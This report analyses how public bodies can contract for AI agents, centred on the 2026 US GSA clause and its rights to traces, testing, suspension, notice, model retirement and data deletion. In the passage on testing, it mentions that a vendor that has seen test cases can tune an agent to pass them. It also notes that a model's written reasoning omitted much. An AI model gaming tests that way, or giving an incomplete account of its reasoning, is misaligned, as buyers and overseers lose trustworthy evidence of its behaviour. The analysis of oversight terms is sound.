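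In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the average term was seven years. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts, with the rule "no test, no renewal". This suits agents, since the model may change several times a year. Kim and Kesari also argue, less convincingly, that testing and audit clauses could have exposed the false fraud findings made by Michigan's MiDAS. An audit might have found them sooner, but the agency had written the faulty rules itself and would have had to act on the result.

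### When the vendor offers only its standard terms

A town of 20,000 people has little hope of negotiating with a global software company. The US federal government could draw up its own AI clause in 2026, but a small buyer usually receives a link to the vendor's terms. Johnson and colleagues found that city employees could often buy cheap AI tools with a purchasing card, and that the city then accepted the vendor's terms without negotiation. One city learned that its contract allowed only five support calls when it was already struggling to reach the vendor.

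The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests a gap analysis for off-the-shelf products, a line-by-line comparison of the vendor's terms with the buyer's needs. For example, a vendor might keep logs for only 30 days, change the model without notice and promise to report incidents "without undue delay". The town can copy the logs every night and rerun 50 test cases each week to look for signs of a new model, though a test this small will catch only large changes. It cannot close the gap on incident reporting, because it cannot make the vendor report sooner.

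The town then has to decide which actions it can allow despite the gap. It might let the agent draft letters that staff read, but not let it change addresses. The town can buy less of the product like this without any concession from the vendor. It can also ask for one or two specific clauses instead of a whole schedule. For example, the Australian template has a short clause under which terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree" have no effect. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* notes that buyers can adapt the template's AI clauses for other agreements.

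Buying together gives small public bodies more bargaining power and spreads the legal costs. It is already the normal route in the United States. Kim and Kesari report that states negotiated more than four out of five of the contracts in the larger set through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state agrees terms that others can adopt. But a weak contract spreads just as easily. Johnson and colleagues found that cities that adopted another government's contract often did not renegotiate it to add their own terms. A town gets the most from a joint purchase if it takes part before the lead buyer signs and if the contract allows local limits on such things as escalation time.

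Public bodies can share the work of drafting contracts more easily than they can buy together. The GovAI Coalition offers its members a template vendor agreement and a hub for contracts. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to pick the parts that mattered most to them, which is sensible provided somebody checks what they left out. Three of the cities had also set up an AI review separate from procurement, which can catch free and cheap tools that purchasing officers don't see.

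Sometimes a public body should not buy the agent. Some interviewees described cases in which their purchasing process had let them reject a product with warning signs. A town that does so keeps its existing delays and errors, which also hurts claimants. Refusing is easiest to justify when the vendor will not provide a trace or a stop control for an action that could leave someone without money or reveal where they live. If the agent would only answer questions about opening hours, poor terms are a much weaker reason to refuse.

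### What strict terms cost small vendors

Strict terms can drive away the small firms a city most wants to attract. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting one city's rules on traces, tests and reports costs a vendor 30,000. A firm with 100 customers under the same rules can recover this by charging each one 300, while a firm with three has to charge each one 10,000. If those three customers are cities with different rules, the small firm's total cost rises to 90,000. When only one large company can afford to bid, the city cannot compare offers, and its right to terminate is worth less because it has no other vendor to switch to.

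Kim and Kesari expect clear, standard clauses to have the opposite effect, since small firms without specialists in government sales would know what to expect. They give no figures on how many firms bid under different terms, so this is a plausible guess. Both effects could occur at once, and both are reasons to use the same wording in many cities.

The terms also differ in cost. A vendor that has tested its agent can report the results cheaply, though small firms, fearing competitors, were the most reluctant to disclose details in the GovAI Coalition's forms. Management certificates and yearly outside audits cost much more. A small company's unlimited liability may be worth little, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated thousands of claimants. The city could cap liability at a few times the annual fee, pay for the audit itself as the EU clauses provide, and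 require certificates only for agents that act on cases.

If the bids are still too few or too expensive, the office should limit what the agent may do before it gives up the trace or the stop control. An agent that only drafts letters needs fewer tests and less insurance, so more firms can afford to offer one. The office can add address changes in a later contract, once it has a year of its own error figures and the vendor knows what the work costs.

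## The US federal AI clause of 2026 and what it secures

A small public body can copy contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, which vendors find hard to ignore. Since 19 October 2026, the GSA has required a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, when it buys products built on large language models. The clause gives the government access to records of an agent's steps, time to test a replacement model, and the right to suspend use. Several of these rights only require the vendor to make an effort, and they do little directly for the people whose cases an agent handles.

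### How the clause changed

GSA published the first draft in March 2026, soon after the government's public break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies. It also banned foreign AI, including foreign components.

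In its June revision, GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American models as much as possible, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA issued a third version. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the changes.

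| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A contractor supplies or uses AI under the contract | A language model processes government data, with exceptions | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature |
| Companies behind the vendor | Vendor answers for all of them | Vendor exercises "due diligence"; separate duties for four roles | Vendor uses "best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
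| Records of an agent's steps | A required minimum | Still required | Required to the extent that the system performs and records the steps |
| Notice of a breach of the clause | None, apart from security incidents | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | A percentage of contract value, left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

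The clause is a "class deviation", which means GSA can use it before formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA either withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation after another round of public comment. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts. A city that copies the clause should record which version it used, because the wording may change again.

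### What the commenters wanted

Companies objected most to answering for things that only a model provider controls. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many contractors are integrators, that large model providers offer them fixed terms, and that these contractors may learn of a change to a model only from published release notes. The Coalition asked GSA to drop the duty to report every breach or limit it to breaches that put government data at risk, to set a standard cap on decommissioning costs, and to accept reasonable efforts where the draft imposed absolute duties. GSA moved towards the industry's position on all three requests.

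Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this too, by applying the clause to subcontractors that handle government data. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, asked for a phased timetable, but the clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA issued it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA went ahead with it.

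Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University made the main academic contribution by proposing a test for which records the government should control. The final clause has a similar definition of "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works. A log without names could still show that a benefits agency had started checking one type of claim more closely, so a vendor shouldn't treat it as ordinary product data.

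The most political dispute was over "unbiased AI principles", which an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to apply when they buy language models. The June draft required vendors to ensure that their models were truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. The version now in force requires them to use "reasonable efforts" to make the models prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", arguing that nobody knows what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version would do far less harm but could still let an official put political pressure on a vendor.

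The clause's standard of "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers sets no limit on how many payslips an agent may misread, so a benefits office would still need its own acceptance test for accuracy.

The companies' complaint about control is partly fair. An integrator can't disclose training data it has never seen, but it chose the model and could have picked a provider that gives longer notice or better documents. The Coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model providers and publish a list of those that accept. This would probably help small vendors more than softening the clause's wording again. It also seems feasible, since GSA reached its own purchasing agreement with Anthropic in October.

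### Records of what an agent did

Paragraph (f) covers the records of an agent's work. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the vendor must provide a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, which models it chose to use, the sources it retrieved, and the access that human reviewers had. The agency must be able to obtain all this through a documented API, an interface that lets its own software request the data. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is sensible given how much Google's model left out of its written reasoning.

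The invented housing-benefit office could still find such a summary useless. When its agent changed Mr Silva's address instead of Ms Ahmed's, an accurate summary might have listed only a search, an opened file and a changed address. Without the claimant numbers, nobody could tell from it that the agent had opened the wrong file.

The phrase "to the extent" weakens the duty further, because a vendor only has to hand over what its system records. The March draft at least set a minimum, which included the reasons for choosing a model and direct links to sources. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the vendor can satisfy the final clause by using best efforts to develop it and providing an interim substitute.

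Zava recommends retrieving one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing. The housing office could also run the sample schedule's reconstruction test on the summaries during the pilot. If staff can't reconstruct the cases, the office should write the missing fields into the contract and keep the affected actions switched off until the vendor supplies those fields.

Privacy rules can also limit what a trace records. The June draft called for audit logs that track processing without capturing any government data. A trace that points to register entries instead of copying them can satisfy such a rule, but the office would have to agree this with the vendor in advance, because an engineer who reads the rule strictly might also remove the claimant number.

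### Testing, suspension and notice

Paragraph (j) lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as users have it, including its instructions and settings. This is much better than testing the model alone, which may read payslips well in a demonstration but badly once the vendor connects it to the office's files. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses, so an agency could check whether an agent opens the right file.

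The March draft required vendors to provide the tools for these tests, whereas the final clause requires only "best efforts". The March draft also let the government keep its test cases secret. A vendor that has seen the cases can tune its agent to pass them. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft required disclosure only if the government cited bias as grounds for action against the vendor.

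Automated tests are riskier with an agent than with a chatbot because an agent could harm someone by changing a real address during a test, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer to a made-up question. The office would need made-up claimants in the live register, or a copy of the register with the same settings, and the contract should specify who provides this.

The right to suspend use "at any time" improves on both drafts. Under those, suspension lasted until performance problems had been dealt with, so a vendor could have argued that there was no problem or that it had already fixed it. An official can now suspend use before investigating. But the right doesn't guarantee a working stop control or a list of unfinished tasks, and it covers the language model as a whole, so the housing office would still want a separate switch for address changes.

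The notice deadlines are long for a service this busy. If the agent makes 20 wrong address changes a day and the vendor takes the full 72 hours to report the fault, 60 people could have the wrong address. The four-hour limit in the sample schedule would reduce that to ten. The 72-hour deadline also applies only to a material violation of the clause, and an agent that misreads a payslip may not have violated any of it. The June draft had a separate duty to report incidents, but the Coalition complained that it was about cybersecurity and did not define an AI incident.

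The vendor must also report any material change that makes a model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, and it has seven calendar days from identifying the change to do so. Seven days usually include five working days, enough for 100 wrong address changes at the same rate. A vendor that doesn't check its model for these problems may never identify one. The office's best protection is its own right to test. If it reran its test cases every night, it might notice a large drop in accuracy before the vendor did.

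### Standard terms and subcontractors

When a vendor's terms conflict with the clause, the clause prevails, even if an employee has clicked "I agree". For example, the clause's rules on model changes would override terms that let the vendor replace a model without warning. But if the terms allow only five support calls a year and the clause doesn't mention support, that limit probably stands. Buyers therefore have to read the standard terms for anything the clause doesn't cover.

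The clause also can't change the vendor's contract with its model provider. It relies on flow-down, in which the vendor passes the requirements on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a vendor can show compliance through flow-down terms, written assurances from subcontractors and records of its own checks.

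A model provider would normally count as a subcontractor if it handles government data, for example by receiving claimants' documents on its own servers. A provider that publishes a model for others to download may never see such data. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the publisher does not owe the city notice of a fault, but it also cannot retire the copy the vendor is using.

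### When a provider retires a model

Model providers regularly withdraw old versions, and an agent that depends on one stops working unless the vendor switches it to another model. Paragraph (i) requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the new model alongside the old one. The government gets at least 30 calendar days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft, which had the same periods, did not define "major" or "minor", so a vendor might label a change that affects every case as minor. A contract could avoid disputes over these labels by requiring 30 days for any change of model behind an agent that can alter records.

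If an outside provider controls the retirement, the vendor instead has five business days to pass on the provider's notice, and must use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor as soon as it becomes available.

A recent retirement shows how much time this leaves. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended a newer model, according to Zava. If the housing-benefit agent had run on Sonnet 4.5 and the vendor had used all the time the clause allows, the calendar would have looked like this:

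| Date | Event | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The model provider notifies the vendor | 61 |
| 7 October | The vendor passes on the notice, on the fifth business day | 54 |
| 6 November | A 30-day evaluation ends | 24 |
| 30 November | The old model stops working | 0 |

The office would have had 24 days to get any faults fixed. Only 13 of those were federal working days, because Veterans Day and Thanksgiving fell within the period.

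This calendar also assumes that the new model works with the agent on 7 October. An integrator may first have to rewrite the agent's instructions for the new model. If the rewrite takes two weeks, only ten days remain after the evaluation.

If the evaluation finds a serious fault, the office has to test again with new cases after the fix. A second 30-day evaluation would end six days after the retirement date even if the fix took no time. If the fix takes two weeks, the whole sequence needs 7 + 30 + 14 + 30 = 81 days, 20 more than the provider gave.

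Stricter wording would not add those 20 days, since the vendor doesn't control how much notice the provider gives. The office can gain some of that time itself. Anthropic publishes its models' retirement dates, so an official who checks its page weekly would probably learn of a retirement before a slow vendor passed it on. The office could also start testing a successor when it comes out, rather than waiting for notice that the old model will be retired. If the test cases are ready and software can check the results, an evaluation may take days instead of a month.

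Vendors can also withdraw the testing tools. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard and API, which developers use to test models, on the day Sonnet 4.5 retired. An office that had built its tests there would have had to move them while evaluating a new model. Offices should keep their test cases and expected results in ordinary files that they control.

The contract can settle in advance what happens if the replacement hasn't passed by the retirement date. The successor may draft letters that staff read, but address changes and payment proposals stay switched off until it passes, and the city pays nothing for them. Suppose staff have to handle 200 of these requests a day at 12 minutes each, or 2,400 minutes in total. They save 400 minutes of checking, and the team of ten has another 400 to spare. Covering the remaining 1,600 minutes would require five borrowed colleagues.

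A rule like this also avoids the weakness of "reasonable efforts", because the city needs only a test result and a date to apply it, rather than emails and witnesses to prove that a vendor didn't try hard enough. The rule is fair to a vendor whose provider refused to cooperate, since the vendor loses the fee for work the agent didn't do but doesn't have to pay damages.

### Leaving the vendor

A public body may end the contract if a replacement fails, so it needs to know what it can keep. Under the drafts, the government owned its data and "custom developments", which included configurations and workflows the vendor created specifically for it. Instructions written for the housing-benefit agent would probably qualify.

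The Coalition wanted to exclude prompt libraries, workflow templates and agents that a vendor reuses for other customers. The final clause protects material the vendor developed independently of the contract, so the two sides could still disagree about instructions that mix a general template with local rules. The data-return term in the sample schedule avoids that disagreement by naming the instructions, and the office could add the tool connections to it.

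The June draft also required vendors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats. It prohibited formats, restrictions or extra charges that would seriously hinder a move to another service. The Coalition objected that vendors should be able to charge for exports beyond their standard tools. Such a charge is reasonable for an unusual request made in the last week of a contract, but a buyer can avoid it by describing the export beforehand.

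When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including backups and customised model weights, and document the deletion. This can destroy evidence, because the vendor must also delete the agent's traces if they count as government data. Both drafts required vendors to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which is far too short for a benefits office.

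The vendor need not delete anything if the government directs otherwise in writing. The housing office should therefore export the traces, open them in another system, and reconstruct a few cases before letting the vendor delete its copies. The Coalition pointed out that cloud companies often hold the backups and delete them on a fixed schedule. The office could accept a later deletion date for backups, provided the vendor names the date and nobody uses the backups before then.

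The cap on decommissioning costs limits what the government can recover when it has to remove a failed system. If an order were worth 240,000 a year and removing the agent cost 100,000 (both invented figures), the vendor would pay at most 60,000 and the public body would pay the rest. The June draft based its cap on the value of the contract, which can include many orders, so a cap based on one order may be much lower.

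The vendor pays only if the government terminates for cause, meaning that the vendor failed to meet its obligations. In both drafts, the failure had to concern the unbiased AI principles. If a provider retires a model and the vendor passes on the notice in time, the vendor may have done everything the contract requires. The buyer would then bear the cost of moving unless it had negotiated better terms.

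### What other US rules have to provide

The March draft required the vendor to supply, on request, information that an agency needs to assess an agent's risks, but it did not require anyone to do that assessment before launch. Memorandum M-25-21 requires the assessment for high-impact AI in federal agencies. This division of work is reasonable because the vendor knows how the agent behaves and the agency knows what happens to someone whose payment stops. But if an agency decides that its system isn't high-impact, it may have all the clause's rights to information without having to do an assessment.

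The March draft did not provide for a staffed fallback either. It asked vendors to give the government a means of human oversight and intervention, but no contract with a vendor could ensure that 34 trained caseworkers are available when the agent stops. M-25-21 also sets no staffing level, so the agency has to provide the people from its own budget.

The draft gave no remedy to people an agent has harmed, and neither Will nor Zava mentions one in the final version. The contract is between the government and the vendor, so Ms Ahmed would generally have no right to enforce it. If the agency recovers decommissioning costs, the money does not automatically go to claimants.

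Her protection comes mainly from older law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments to someone who still claims to qualify. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, so the protection varies with the benefit. Many programmes also have appeal rules. These rights apply whether a person or an agent proposed the cut. But claimants have to know something went wrong and act in time, which many people in Michigan could not do.

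A US city has more gaps to fill because M-25-21 doesn't bind it, but it may still get the clause. The March draft defined "Government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA, and state and local governments can buy technology from GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA planned to add the clause to that catalogue on 6 November 2026. A city that orders an agent this way should check whether its order includes the clause, and whether it can use the rights to test and suspend or only the federal contracting officer can.
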